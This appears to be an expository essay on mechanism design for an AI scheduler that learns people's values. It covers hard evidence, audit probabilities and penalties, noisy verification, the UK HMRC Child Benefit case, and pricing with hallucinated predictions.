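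Threats don't help either. If the scheduler committed to an estimate of 0.2 for anyone who showed no log, Ruth would show hers. But the scheduler would also have to use 0.2 for people who have no log, although their average value is 0.5. The average squared error of its estimates would roughly double.

The 2019 result assumes that people's types are independent, that each person's evidence concerns only herself, that evidence is normal, and that nobody can make payments. All types of a given person must also rank the outcomes in the same order or in exactly the reverse order. The designer must want to maximize a weighted sum of people's payoffs, possibly plus a term of her own, where each person's weight can depend on that person's type. The flat fits if the scheduler maximizes the sum of each flatmate's value for quiet times the logarithm of her hours, which makes the proportional split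 ideal. Each flatmate's best choice of what to show then doesn't depend on what the others show.

Commitment can matter a lot when the designer has a different aim. In an example from the survey by Ben-Porath and colleagues, a person has a number from 1 to 1,000 and wants the designer to guess as high as possible. The number 1,000 is twice as likely as any other, and the person can prove any number except 1,000. Suppose the designer cares only about guessing exactly right. Without commitment, the designer's best guess after silence is 1,000, so the person stays silent whatever the number is, and the guess is right with probability 2/1001. If the designer commits to guessing 0 after silence, the person shows proof whenever they have it, and the probability rises to 999/1001.

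If she wants to minimize her squared error instead, guessing 0 is a bad policy because she is off by 1,000 whenever the number is 1,000. She can raise the guess to 1 without discouraging anyone above 1 from showing proof. Raising it further makes a few more people stay silent but reduces the error at 1,000. Lipman calculates that the best guess is 61.76, the average for people whose number is 1,000 or at most 61. Those are exactly the people who stay silent at that guess, so a designer who can't commit would make the same one.

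Osun and Ozbay (2025), in a paper also titled *Evidence Games*, ran a laboratory experiment to test the prediction that commitment has no value. One person had evidence about the quality of her work and could show all, some or none of it, but could not invent any. Another person set her pay and wanted it to reflect her true performance. The experiment compared games in which he chose her pay after seeing the evidence with games in which he committed in advance to a payment for every possible disclosure, including none. In theory, both kinds of game should have had the same result, but commitment raised her pay and helped him judge her more accurately.

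Osun and Ozbay explain the difference by lying aversion, since some people show unfavorable evidence even when it costs them money. If Ruth disliked hiding her log, she might show it in return for a promise of slightly more hours than it warranted, even if she could get more by staying silent. Without the promise, she would expect only the hours the log warranted and might not show it. Commitment therefore has value because, given her dislike of hiding the log, the scheduler doesn't have to compensate her fully for telling the truth.

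### When people adapt to the rule

The theory that makes commitment unnecessary takes people's types as given, so it doesn't account for how being able to hide bad results may change what people do. Ben-Porath and colleagues give the example of a manager who cares only about the next stock price. She can choose a project worth 4 for certain or one that is equally likely to be worth 6 or 0. If investors expect the safe project, they will price the company at 4 when she discloses nothing. She can then gamble, show a 6 if she gets one and has proof, and keep quiet about a 0. Investors therefore can't count on her choosing the safe project, and the company's average value falls below 4. In models of this kind, the loss can approach half of the best achievable value.

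In *Costly Evidence and the Value of Commitment*, Preusser (2022) studies a case where a person shapes her own type after the designer announces a rule. In one application, an agency decides whether to fund a regional government's project. Suppose funding costs 0.6, the project's average value is fixed at 0.5, and the region can choose how risky to make the project. Without a binding rule, the agency will fund anything worth at least 0.6. If the region has little reason to avoid risk, it will choose a project with a five-in-six chance of being worth 0.6 and otherwise worth nothing. The agency then funds only projects worth exactly what they cost, so it does no better than if it refused every project unseen.

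If the agency can commit to funding only projects worth at least 0.8, the region will take a bigger risk, with a five-in-eight chance of reaching 0.8. The agency then gains 0.2 on each project it funds. To keep this gain, it must reject a project worth 0.7 even though funding it would be worthwhile. If risk is expensive for the region, the agency may also have to promise to fund some failures, because the region might otherwise choose a safe project worth 0.5. Under Preusser's best rule, the agency therefore funds high-value projects, rejects middling ones and sometimes funds low-value ones. Preusser also applies the model to courts and considers such commitment unrealistic for judges, who might have to convict defendants who are probably innocent.

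A value learner faces the same problem if people adjust their lives to its rule. Suppose the scheduler gives extra hours to anyone whose studies make quiet valuable enough to justify them. Ruth could enroll in a course just demanding enough to qualify. Her timetable would then be genuine evidence that she needs quiet, but she would have taken on that need to get the hours.

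## How often must the system check, and how hard must it punish?

To check a record, a librarian may have to go through a month of visits by hand, and the flatmate whose visits she reads gives up some privacy. Economists use the word audit for a check of one report that burdens the checker, the person checked, or both. If the scheduler audited every claim, it would never give anyone hours for a false one, but the burden of the audits could outweigh the benefit of the better schedule. It therefore has to choose which claims to audit and what to do when it finds a lie.

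### Auditing only the reports that tempt liars

Firms often borrow by promising a fixed payment, even though a payment that rose and fell with their success would spread the risk better. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, traced this to the cost of checking. In his model, an entrepreneur has a project whose return only she can see. An audit would show an investor the exact return but would cost the entrepreneur money. Before either of them knows the return, they agree on what she will pay and when there will be an audit.

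Every unaudited report must carry the same payment, say $50, because otherwise she would report whichever unaudited return let her pay less. She will ask for an audit only if she would then pay less than $50, including the cost of the audit. Townsend proved, under some assumptions about costs and attitudes to risk, that the best contract of this kind audits only returns below a certain level. Debt works roughly this way, since a firm has to open its books only if it defaults. In the flat, the profitable lie is to overstate, so the scheduler should audit high claims and can accept low ones unchecked.

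Under Townsend's basic contract, the investor audits a given report either always or never, but Townsend also showed that auditing at random can be better. Suppose the investor audits every report of a low return. An entrepreneur who earned a high return but reported a low one would be certain to lose everything, so she strictly prefers to be honest. The investor can audit slightly less often without tempting her to lie, and each skipped audit saves money.

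### Rare audits and large penalties

How rare audits can be depends on the penalty. Suppose a lie gains V if it succeeds and costs L if an audit exposes it. If the audit probability is p, a liar gains (1 − p)V − pL on average. She has no reason to lie when

p ≥ V / (V + L).

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) uses this condition in experiments with language models, adding terms for the effort of preparing a true or a false account.

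Ruth gains 7.4 hours a week by claiming 1 when the others are honest. If the scheduler only cut her back to her honest share of 8 hours when it caught her, L would be zero and it would need to audit every such claim. If it gave her no hours that week, it would need to audit only 48 percent of them. Giving her no hours for four weeks would reduce this to 19 percent, and giving her none for a year would reduce it to less than 2 percent.

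In theory, the scheduler could go on like this until it almost never audited and ruined anyone it caught. Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, associate this idea with Gary Becker's and George Stigler's work on preventing crime. In their model, a tax collector doesn't know how much money a person has, and they rule the idea out by assuming that nobody can pay more than she owns. The law also limits what a tax collector or a manager may do to a liar.

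In one of their examples, half of the people have $1, a quarter have $2 and a quarter have $3. An audit costs the collector $1, and anyone she catches lying loses everything. The following scheme raises the most money after audit costs:

| Reported wealth | Payment without an audit | Chance of an audit | Payment if the audit confirms the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1.00 | 3/5 | $1 |
| $2 | $2.00 | 1/5 | $0 |
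| $3 | $2.20 | 0 | – |

An honest person with $3 keeps 80 cents. If she reported $2, she would keep $1 four times out of five, and if she reported $1, she would keep $2 two times out of five. Either way, she would keep 80 cents on average. The collector audits low reports most because richer people are tempted to make them.

The scheme also refunds the full $2 to an honest person after an audit. The refund lets the collector charge more when she doesn't audit, which makes reporting $2 less attractive to someone with $3, who gains from lying only if there is no audit. Honest people therefore prefer to be audited. Border and Sobel note that they still do when they dislike risk, a case that Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png studied in detail.

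With larger rewards, the collector could audit less often. She could audit a report of $2 one time in a hundred if she gave an honest person their $2 back plus another $47.50. However, this would raise her average income after audit costs only from $1.10 to about $1.12 per person, and people might doubt that she would ever pay such a reward. Border and Sobel therefore don't let the collector give back more than a person has paid.

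### A cutoff below which nobody needs an audit

Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, ask how few audits are enough when the penalty has a limit. In their main example, students grade their own home exams, and a teacher can make some students retake the exam under supervision. Every student wants a high grade, while the teacher wants each grade to match the student's true score. The teacher's rule must make honesty a best choice whatever the other students do, and it must never give an honest student a grade below her true score. No grade can be lower than −k, so k is the largest penalty beyond losing the grade itself.

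In the flat, the grade is the value for quiet that the scheduler credits to each flatmate. It announces a cutoff c, never audits a claim of c or less, and credits anyone who makes such a claim with c. It audits a higher claim r with probability

(r − c) / (r + k).

The scheduler credits the flatmate with r if it doesn't audit her claim or if the audit confirms it. If the audit shows that she lied, the scheduler credits her with −k.

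A larger penalty k reduces the number of audits but doesn't change a liar's average payoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.4 and Ruth falsely claims 0.8. If k is 0, the scheduler audits her with probability 0.4/0.8, or one half. She gets 0.8 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.4. If k is 1, the audit probability falls to 0.4/1.8, or two ninths. She then gets 0.8 with probability seven ninths and −1 with probability two ninths, which again averages 0.4. For any false claim r above the cutoff c, the average payoff is r − p(r + k), where p is the audit probability, and this always equals c.

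The drawback is that the scheduler treats everyone below the cutoff as if they were at the cutoff. If one of Ines's flatmates valued quiet at only 0.2 and the other two at 0.4, an accurate schedule would give Ines 17.8 hours, but she gets 16 with a cutoff of 0.4.

A lower cutoff makes the schedule more accurate but requires more audits. If 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 are equally likely values, the trade looks like this:

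| Cutoff | Average excess credit | Share of people audited, k = 0 | Share of people audited, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 48% | 18% |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 21% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 6% | 3% |

Meir and colleagues prove that no rule meeting their requirements can improve on this trade-off. If c is the most a liar can expect to get under such a rule, honest people must also get at least c, or some of them would lie. The rule therefore gives at least as much excess credit as a cutoff rule with the same c. When it doesn't audit an honest person who claims r, it must credit her with at least r. An unaudited liar who claims r would get the same credit, so the rule can limit her to c on average only by auditing that claim with probability at least (r − c)/(r + k), which is exactly the probability the cutoff rule uses.

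The cutoff rule keeps people honest whatever the distribution of types, but a designer who knows the distribution can choose the cutoff that gives the accuracy she wants. Using the distribution of SAT scores, Meir and colleagues calculate that a teacher with k = 0 could keep the average excess below 5 percent of the grade by retesting 20 percent of students. If she doesn't know the distribution, she can set each student's cutoff based on what all the others report, so that no student can influence her own cutoff. With n students, the average excess is then at most 1/n above the target, and the teacher needs no extra audits. That bound is too loose to help much in a flat of four, where 1/n is a quarter, but the added error would be negligible for a system with thousands of users.

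The proof covers grades, which each student can receive without taking anything from the others. Hours in the flat do come at the others' expense, but with k = 0 the rule still deters Ruth. If she claimed 0.8 while the others were honest, she would get 13.3 hours half the time and none otherwise, an average of 6.7 hours, compared with 8 if she were honest.

Under the original grading rule, however, a liar does exactly as well as an honest person at or below the cutoff, so honesty depends on how people break ties. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) assumes that they break ties in the way that is worst for the auditor. It considers programs such as Supplemental Security Income in the United States, which pays only applicants who claim less than $2,000 in countable assets. In one of its examples, half of the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to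 a payment of 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming 2 is 4. If the agency audits a quarter of the claims for 2, a liar expects 2 − 4 × ¼ = 1, the same as she would get by being honest. If it audits slightly more than a quarter, everyone is honest and the agency's payoff is just under 1.875 per applicant. At exactly a quarter, everyone entitled to 1 may claim 2, which would cut the payoff to 0.25. The agency should therefore audit a little more often than the formula requires.

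Das and colleagues also let the agency tolerate some lies if preventing them would cost too much. They show that larger penalties can only help the agency, assuming that an audit never marks an honest report as false.

### Auditing only the claims that decide

Erlanson and Kleiner (2020), in *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*, study a group that must adopt or reject a proposal affecting all its members, without using payments. Each person's type is the amount she adds to the proposal's value to the designer, and it is negative if it counts against adoption. In the simplest case, it is also the proposal's value to that person. The designer wants to adopt the proposal if the types add up to more than zero, and can learn anyone's type at a cost.

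Under the best rule, each person can vote for or against the proposal, or state an exact value. A plain vote has a fixed baseline weight, while a stated value counts for that value minus the cost of auditing it. The designer audits only decisive claims. A claim is decisive if the person who made it gets the outcome she wants but would not have got it with a plain vote. If an audited claim is a lie, the designer makes the opposite decision.

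Suppose the flat is deciding whether to ban music after nine, and only Ines and Ruth care. Each values the ban at between −$100 and $100, with every amount equally likely, and an audit costs $10. The best baseline weight is about 35, so stating a value is worthwhile only if it is above about $45 in either direction. Ines says the ban is worth $80 to her, which counts as 70 votes for it. Ruth says it would cost her $60, which counts as 50 against. The ban passes, but Ines would have lost by 50 to 35 with a plain vote, so the scheduler audits her. It doesn't audit Ruth because she didn't get what she wanted.

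If Ruth had claimed $90 instead, she would have won by 80 to 70. Her claim would then have been decisive, and the scheduler would have audited it, found the lie and passed the ban anyway. The outcome would have been the same as if she had been honest.

The rule requires fewer audits because it ignores differences between mild preferences. If an audit cost $20, the baseline weight would rise to about 43, and only values above about $63 would be worth stating. The rule subtracts the audit cost for a similar reason. If Ines's claim changes the decision only when the scheduler counts it in full, the benefit is smaller than the cost of the audit it would require.

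However, two liars can protect each other. Erlanson and Kleiner give an example in which audits are free, a plain vote counts as 1, and three people have types −5, 2 and 2. If all three are honest, the proposal fails. If one supporter claims 6, the proposal passes, but her claim is decisive, so the designer audits her and catches the lie. If both supporters claim 6, the proposal would still pass if either one had cast a plain vote instead. Neither claim is decisive, so the designer audits nobody. A group of users who exaggerated together could get past a value learner that followed this rule.

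### Too few audits, or penalties that are too small

When people compete for a single item, an audit is useful only if it could change who gets it. In 2014, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman worked out how to allocate such an item when each audit has a cost. As Erlanson and Kleiner summarize the result, the designer names a favored person in advance, who gets the item unless somebody else claims a value above a threshold. Then the item goes to the person whose value is highest after subtracting the cost of auditing that person. If the flat had one good desk and Ruth were the favored person, the scheduler would need no audits in a week when nobody else's claim exceeded the threshold.

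*Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022) gives the condition for honesty in a version with one person:

p(s) ≥ p(s′) − q(s′).

Here p(s) is the probability that the item goes to someone who reports type s, and q(s′) is the probability that the designer audits a report of s′. The right-hand side is the probability of getting the item by reporting s′ without being audited. If honest people of some type never get the item, the designer must audit every report that wins it.

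This assumes that the designer audits before she hands over the item, so that a liar gets nothing. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025) point out in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* that a liar who is audited only afterwards has already received some benefit. In Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's (2017) model of this problem, the designer always learns the winner's type after the allocation but can take back only part of the item's value, much as a university might revoke part of a scholarship.

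Suppose the designer always catches a liar who wins but can take back only half of the value. The liar keeps the other half, so to keep everyone honest, the designer can't give people with the highest claims more than twice the chance of winning that people with the lowest claims get. In Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's solution, even people with the highest possible type only make a shortlist and can't be sure of winning.

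A designer may also have time for only a fixed number of audits. Erlanson and Kleiner (2024), in *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*, study a designer with several identical items to allocate, such as work permits, and fewer audits than items. Suppose the flat has two desks and the scheduler can make one audit. If the desks always went to the two flatmates who claimed the greatest need, a flatmate who hardly needed a desk would get none by being honest but might get one by lying.

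The scheduler could instead audit the highest claim, give that person a desk if she was honest, and raffle the other desk among the remaining three. An honest flatmate would have at least a one-in-three chance of a desk, while anyone whose highest claim was a lie would certainly get nothing. Honesty would be better by a wide margin, so the scheduler could award both desks on merit some of the time without making lying worthwhile.

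Erlanson and Kleiner's best rule uses two cutoffs. With two desks and one audit, a claim above the higher cutoff wins a desk if it is among the top two. A claim between the cutoffs wins only if it is the highest. The scheduler audits one of these winners at random and raffles any desk that is left. The raffle keeps people with low types honest only while they don't know what the others have claimed. If they knew that two high claims would take both desks, they would lose nothing by lying.

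Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study a good that, like hours and unlike desks, can be finely divided. Everybody wants as much of it as possible, and there are fewer audits than people. Their best rule also randomly audits claims above a cutoff, and the amounts it gives people differ somewhat from what would be ideal if the designer knew their types.

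If people keep coming back, the planner can use future allocations as the penalty. In the model of Dai and colleagues, a planner gives away one item in each round, can't take it back or charge for it, and doesn't know how people's values are distributed. She can audit the winner afterwards, but can punish a lie only through later rounds. Their rule keeps the total loss from giving items to the wrong people below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of rounds. The expected number of audits grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but can grow with the cube of the number of people.

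A simplified calculation shows why so few audits can be enough. Suppose a successful lie gains the benefit of one round, and a liar who is caught loses that benefit in every remaining round. With n rounds left after the current one, the planner needs to audit with probability 1/(1 + n). On average, this adds up to about 7.5 audits over 1,000 rounds and 14.4 over a million. Most of the audits come near the end, when a liar who is caught has few rounds of benefit left to lose.

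### When the threat works too well

If these rules succeed, every claim the scheduler receives is true. An audit then uses resources and gives the scheduler no new information, so the scheduler would rather skip it. But if the flatmates expect it to skip audits, Ruth will go back to claiming 1. Border and Sobel's tax collector has a second reason to skip audits, because she would have to refund the honest people she audited.

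Ben-Porath and colleagues studied problems with hard evidence in which the designer could do just as well without committing to a rule. Erlanson and Kleiner explain that the designer generally can't when checking is costly, because they would break the rule to save money. The penalty in Erlanson and Kleiner's voting rule is easier to believe, since a liar gets only the outcome they would have gotten by being honest.

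Suppose the scheduler can't commit to an audit rate in advance, and the burden of an audit is a tenth of the benefit of exposing a false claim. Auditing high claims is then worthwhile only if at least one in ten is false. If fewer were false, the scheduler would stop auditing, and users would gain by lying. It would audit every high claim if more were false, which would remove the gain from lying. In equilibrium, one high claim in ten is therefore false, and the scheduler audits just often enough to make would-be liars indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

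*Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) analyzes a buyer who can adjust both the contract and the audits but can't commit to the audits in advance. Some lying remains, and the buyer audits more often than he would if he could commit. Being unable to commit can therefore increase both lying and auditing.

One remedy is to delegate the checking to someone with a separate incentive to do it. Border and Sobel suggest that the brigands in their example could create a bureaucracy and reward its officials for following the announced audit schedule. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, show that a government can get the full benefit of committing to an audit policy by delegating tax audits to a manager whose pay depends only on publicly observable totals. The developer of a value learner could similarly pay an outside auditor according to the published number of audits.

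Another remedy is to limit what the auditor knows. In *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017), a person reports to a mediator, who chooses a contract partly at random. The principal, who decides whether to audit, sees the contract but not the report, so the mediator can control how much the principal learns before making that decision.

Committing to outcomes can also replace committing to audits. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) models a regulator who sets a pollution limit for a firm without knowing how cleanly it can operate. She can inspect the firm at a cost, and the firm can shut down if the limit is too strict. If she can commit to both inspections and limits, she inspects some firms at random and rewards the honest ones with a looser limit. If she can commit only to limits, she can still make an inspection credible by promising that, if she skips it,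 she will set a limit so strict that the firm would shut down. She would then gain nothing by skipping it. If she can commit only to inspections, she does no better than if she could commit only to limits, and she may do worse because she may have to inspect some firms that she would rather shut out without inspecting.

In the flat, the scheduler could announce that a claim above the cutoff earns no hours until it has audited the claim. If it skipped the audit, the hours would go to people who value them less, or the room would stand empty. Flatmates could also see whether it kept this promise more easily than whether it had audited half of the high claims or only a third. But the scheduler would have to audit every high claim, which takes more audits than checking them at random.

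## What if the check itself is often wrong?

A scheduler that audits every high claim can still misjudge people, because the record may be wrong. Suppose the library sends the wrong member's log one time in five, and half of its members make at least six visits a month. If the scheduler requires a log with at least six visits, Ines, whose own log meets that requirement, passes 90 percent of the time, while Ruth, whose log doesn't, passes 10 percent of the time. Each flatmate knows how much she values quiet and acts on it, so a mismatch between her claim and the log comes from either a lie or the library's mistake.

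Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design*, introduced the term probabilistic verification for settings like this, where a person can make any claim but might be caught if it is false. They used probabilities because fixed limits on lying had proved disappointing. For example, Gibbard's result about voting holds even if a voter can lie only by swapping two neighboring candidates in her ranking. In practice, larger lies are often riskier. A committee member who once argued in a private e-mail that proposal A was better than B risks exposure by voting for B over A, since somebody might leak the e-mail. If he also told supporters that he preferred A to C, ranking A last is even riskier.

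### Tests that anyone can fail

*Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) models a person who reports her type to a designer, who then chooses a test for her based on the report. She decides privately whether to try. If she tries, her chance of passing depends on the test and on her true type. If she doesn't, she fails, and the designer can't tell that she failed on purpose. Ines could fail on purpose by not handing over her log.

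A check works in only one direction if people can fail it on purpose. If the flatmates couldn't control the result, a test that Ruth rarely passed and Ines rarely failed would tell them apart whichever one wanted to pose as the other. But Ines can fail on purpose to pose as Ruth, so the log only guards against Ruth posing as Ines.

Ball and Kattwinkel prove a revelation principle for this setting. The designer loses nothing by considering only rules under which people report truthfully and try on every test. If a rule relies on someone failing a test on purpose, the designer can instead ask her to try and then treat a pass as a fail.

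The scheduler may have several tests to choose from. Suppose it could ask for café receipts instead, and Ines would pass that test 60 percent of the time and Ruth 20 percent. The log is the better test for someone who claims to be like Ines, because the scheduler can match Ines's pass rate on the receipts while passing Ruth less often. If it counted only two thirds of the passes on the log, chosen at random, Ines would pass 60 percent of the time and Ruth less than 7 percent.

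A test is most discerning for a type if the designer can use it to imitate every other test in this way, keeping that type's chance of passing the same without raising anyone else's. The designer then needs no other test for people who report that type. Such a test doesn't always exist, because one test may be better at screening out Ruth and another at screening out a third flatmate, so the designer may have to pick between them at random.

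If every type does have a most discerning test, one number for each pair of types describes the whole check. Write α(t′|t) for the chance that a person of type t passes the test for type t′. When honest people always pass, these numbers satisfy, for any three types,

α(t₃|t₁) ≥ α(t₃|t₂) × α(t₂|t₁).

If Ruth can pass as a middle type half the time, and a middle type can pass as Ines half the time, then Ruth must be able to pass as Ines at least a quarter of the time. When each lie either always passes or never does, this requirement is Green and Laffont's nested range condition. A check that always accepts small exaggerations and always rejects large ones violates it, but a check whose chance of being passed halves with every extra 0.1 of exaggeration meets the requirement. A check that makes larger lies steadily riskier can therefore support truthful rules that a fixed cutoff can't.

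### How often a lie can pass

Whether lying is worthwhile depends on how often the lie passes the check and what happens when it fails. Suppose a flatmate gets 0.5 from an honest claim that passes, 0.9 from an exaggerated one that passes, and nothing from a claim that fails. If honest claims always pass, she has no reason to exaggerate as long as exaggerated claims pass at most about 56 percent of the time (0.5/0.9). If honest claims pass only 90 percent of the time, honesty gets her 0.45 on average, and the limit falls to 50 percent. False alarms therefore hurt honest people and also make honesty less attractive.

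A penalty for failing can make up for a weak check. If failing costs k, and honest claims pass 90 percent of the time, lying doesn't pay when

q ≤ 0.9 × (0.5 + k) / (0.9 + k).

| Penalty for failing, k | Average result of an honest claim | Highest pass rate at which lying doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.35 | 71% |
| 4.5 | 0 | 83% |

As k grows, the limit approaches 90 percent, so a large enough penalty would deter any lie that passed even slightly less often than the truth. But honest flatmates are penalized one time in ten. With a penalty of 4.5, they gain nothing on average by making a claim, and with a higher penalty they would do better to make no claim.

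This ceiling disappears if there are no false alarms. Caragiannis and colleagues show that if every lie carries some risk of detection, however small, the designer can make any rule truthful by promising large enough payments and withholding them from the liars she catches. In *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms*, Ferraioli and Ventre (2018) use fines similarly, aiming to make honesty so clearly the best choice that people can see it without working out what everyone else might do.

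In one of Ferraioli and Ventre's examples, a designer uses an imprecise GPS logger to check where people say they are. Suppose the logger's error is never more than 10 meters, and she fines only people whose report differs from the reading by more than that. She will never fine an honest person, but she may miss a lie of less than 20 meters. If her device is less likely to catch lies, she needs larger fines, and Ferraioli and Ventre doubt that anyone could enforce the largest. Fines also can't make up for people she can't check at all. For one kind of decision about a public project, they prove that a rule this simple must check a number of people proportional to the population.

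Ball and Kattwinkel rule out such fines by assuming that a person can walk away at any time, even after failing the test. The worst a seller can then do to a buyer is refuse to sell. Suppose buyers value a product at anything from $0 to $100, all equally likely, and it costs nothing to make. Without a check, the seller does best by charging everyone $50. Now suppose the seller adds a check, and a buyer who misstates her value has a chance of passing that falls exponentially with the size of the misstatement, from 82 percent at $10 to 37 percent at $50.

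By Ball and Kattwinkel's formula, the seller should now ask buyers what the product is worth to them and charge between $36 and $64 depending on the answer. A buyer who values it at $100 pays $64 and gains $36. If she claimed to value it at only $36, the price would be $36, but she would pass the check only 28 percent of the time, so her average gain would be $18. The check lets the seller charge more to people who value the product most and sell to some people who would have found $50 too expensive. As the check becomes more accurate, the seller captures more of the buyers' gains, approaching all of them.

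### Most of the people it flags may be honest

Even when a check is accurate, most of the claims it flags can be honest if lies are rare. Suppose 5 percent of claims are lies, and the scheduler's check catches 80 percent of them but also flags 10 percent of honest claims. Out of 1,000 claims, it flags 40 of the 50 lies and 95 of the 950 honest claims. Only about 30 percent of the 135 flagged claims are lies.

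The scheduler penalizes more than two honest people for every liar, which limits the penalties a designer can justify. The ratio gets worse as the penalty deters more lying. If only 1 percent of claims were lies, the scheduler would flag 8 liars and 99 honest people. If nobody lied, everyone it penalized would be honest, but it would have to keep penalizing them to maintain the threat. An exact audit avoids this problem because it flags nobody when nobody lies.

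A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If the scheduler gave the 135 flagged people another check with the same error rates, it would flag 32 of the liars again but only about 10 of the honest people. About 77 percent of those who failed twice would be liars, although the scheduler would catch only 64 percent of all liars. Repeating the same check is much less useful, because an honest flatmate who enters the library by a door without a counter will fail every time.

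The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what happened when HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, dropped its second check on Child Benefit claims. HMRC pays the benefit to families who live in the UK, and it matched claimants to airline data to find people who seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks. The data showed who intended to fly, which isn't proof that they left. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic of Ireland also looked as if they had never returned.

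In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first searched payroll records for signs that a claimant was still working in the UK, which cleared 12 percent of the matches. When HMRC expanded the program in August 2025, it had to use temporary staff. It decided the payroll search was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries, suspended payments immediately and asked people to prove they lived in the UK. Those who had traveled to other European countries got a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

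The National Audit Office estimates that HMRC confirmed the claimant was ineligible in 38 percent of the cases it investigated, compared with 54 percent in the pilot. In another 59 percent, the claimant was eligible or passed the payroll search. The comparison with the pilot is rough, partly because HMRC had started letting people confirm their eligibility by phone. Not all the ineligible claimants had lied, since most fraud and error in Child Benefit comes from people not reporting a change in their circumstances.

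HMRC still put its gross savings from the expansion at £60 million. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. The government kept the savings while eligible families bore much of the cost of the errors, so the savings were a poor guide to whether the check was accurate enough. When HMRC resumed opening new cases in March 2026, it restored the payroll search at the start of the process and gave people a month to respond before suspending payments.

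### Scoring people without accusing them

The cutoff rule of Meir and colleagues fails when audits are noisy, because it gives the maximum penalty to anyone whose audit doesn't match her report, and an honest flatmate's measured value will rarely match exactly. They therefore propose rules that never decide whether someone lied. In the simplest, the scheduler audits a flatmate with probability r, where r is the value she reports. If it audits her, it credits her with 2s − ¾, where s is the value the audit measures. Otherwise, it credits her with r + ¼.

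If her true value is t, and the audits are right on average, her average credit is

¼ + 2rt − r².

This is highest when r equals t, so honesty is Ruth's best choice. Her value is 0.4, and she gets 0.41 on average by reporting it honestly. If she claimed 0.8, she would face more audits and get only 0.25. She also wouldn't gain by making an audit come out low, because her credit rises with s.

An honest person gets at least her true value on average, but a single audit can leave her with less. If Ruth's audit measured 0.2, she would be credited with −0.35. The rule also requires many audits. If all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely, it audits half of all people and credits them with 0.083 too much on average. With exact audits and the same maximum penalty, the cutoff rule would be just as accurate while auditing only 11 percent. Meir and colleagues suspect that if credits can't go below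 zero, no rule with noisy audits can do better than a mixture of auditing everyone and giving everyone full credit.

The rule also relies on audits being right on average. If the library's counter misses half of Ines's visits every month, she does best by reporting the value the scheduler will measure instead of her true one. The rule rewards people for predicting the measurement, which is the same as reporting honestly only when the errors cancel out.

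### Predictions that have nothing to do with the person

If the library only miscounts visits, its figure will usually be close to the truth, so the scheduler can ignore small gaps and treat large ones as signs of lying. But if the library sends someone else's log, an honest flatmate can have as large a gap as a liar, and ignoring small gaps won't protect her.

An AI system can make a similar mistake when it predicts what someone wants. *Randomly Wrong Signals* (Lobel, Moreira and Mouchtaki, 2025) studies a seller who uses machine learning to predict how much a buyer will pay. With some probability γ, the prediction is a hallucination, which looks plausible but is unrelated to this buyer. Otherwise it is correct, apart from a small measurement error in some versions of the paper's model. The seller knows γ but can't tell which predictions are hallucinations.

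In one of their cases, buyers' values run from $0 to $100, with high values increasingly rare, and 77 percent of predictions are hallucinations. If the other predictions are exact, their formula gives these prices:

| Predicted value | Best price |
|---|---|
| Below $14 | $33 |
| $14 to $56 | The prediction |
| $56 to $88 | $56 |
| Above $88 | The prediction |

The seller ignores a very low prediction because she would earn little by following it, even if it were right. She instead charges $33, her best price without a prediction. She follows moderate predictions but caps her price at $56 for higher ones. If the prediction is $80, the buyer will pay $56 if the prediction is right, and may pay it even if the prediction is wrong. For the highest predictions, the possible gain justifies the risk of charging the full predicted amount. When the prediction is $100, charging $100 brings in $23 on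 average, while charging $56 brings in about $21.

Even predictions that aren't hallucinations have small errors, and about half of them are slightly too high. If the seller charges exactly what she predicts, she loses about half of the sales to those buyers. Lobel and colleagues therefore recommend a small discount whenever she follows a prediction. If the typical error is $1, their formula gives a discount of about $3. If she doesn't know how often predictions are hallucinations, the rule that limits her worst possible regret still ignores low predictions, follows middling ones and caps the price for high ones. The cap rises with the prediction, but she never goes back to following the prediction fully.

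These price rules suit a seller who wants revenue. A scheduler built to make accurate estimates should instead average the log's value with the value it would assume without the log, weighting each by the chance that it applies. Suppose the average flatmate's value is 0.5 and a log shows 0.9, but there is a one-in-five chance that the log belongs to someone else. The best estimate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.82.

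### What a secret prediction could extract

In Lobel and colleagues' model, the seller tells the buyer her prediction. In theory, she could earn much more by keeping it secret until the buyer reports a value. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in 1988 that when buyers' private information is correlated, a seller can use each buyer's report to check the others and leave them with no gain. With a single buyer, the seller can check the report against a secret prediction instead.

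Suppose she values a product at either $10 or $20, with equal probability, and one prediction in five is a hallucination. Half of the hallucinations are right by luck, so the prediction is correct 90 percent of the time. The seller always hands over the product and sets these payments, less a cent so that the buyer is willing to take part:

| Buyer's report | Payment if the prediction is $10 | Payment if the prediction is $20 |
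|---|---|---|
| $10 | $7.50 | $32.50 |
| $20 | $42.50 | $17.50 |

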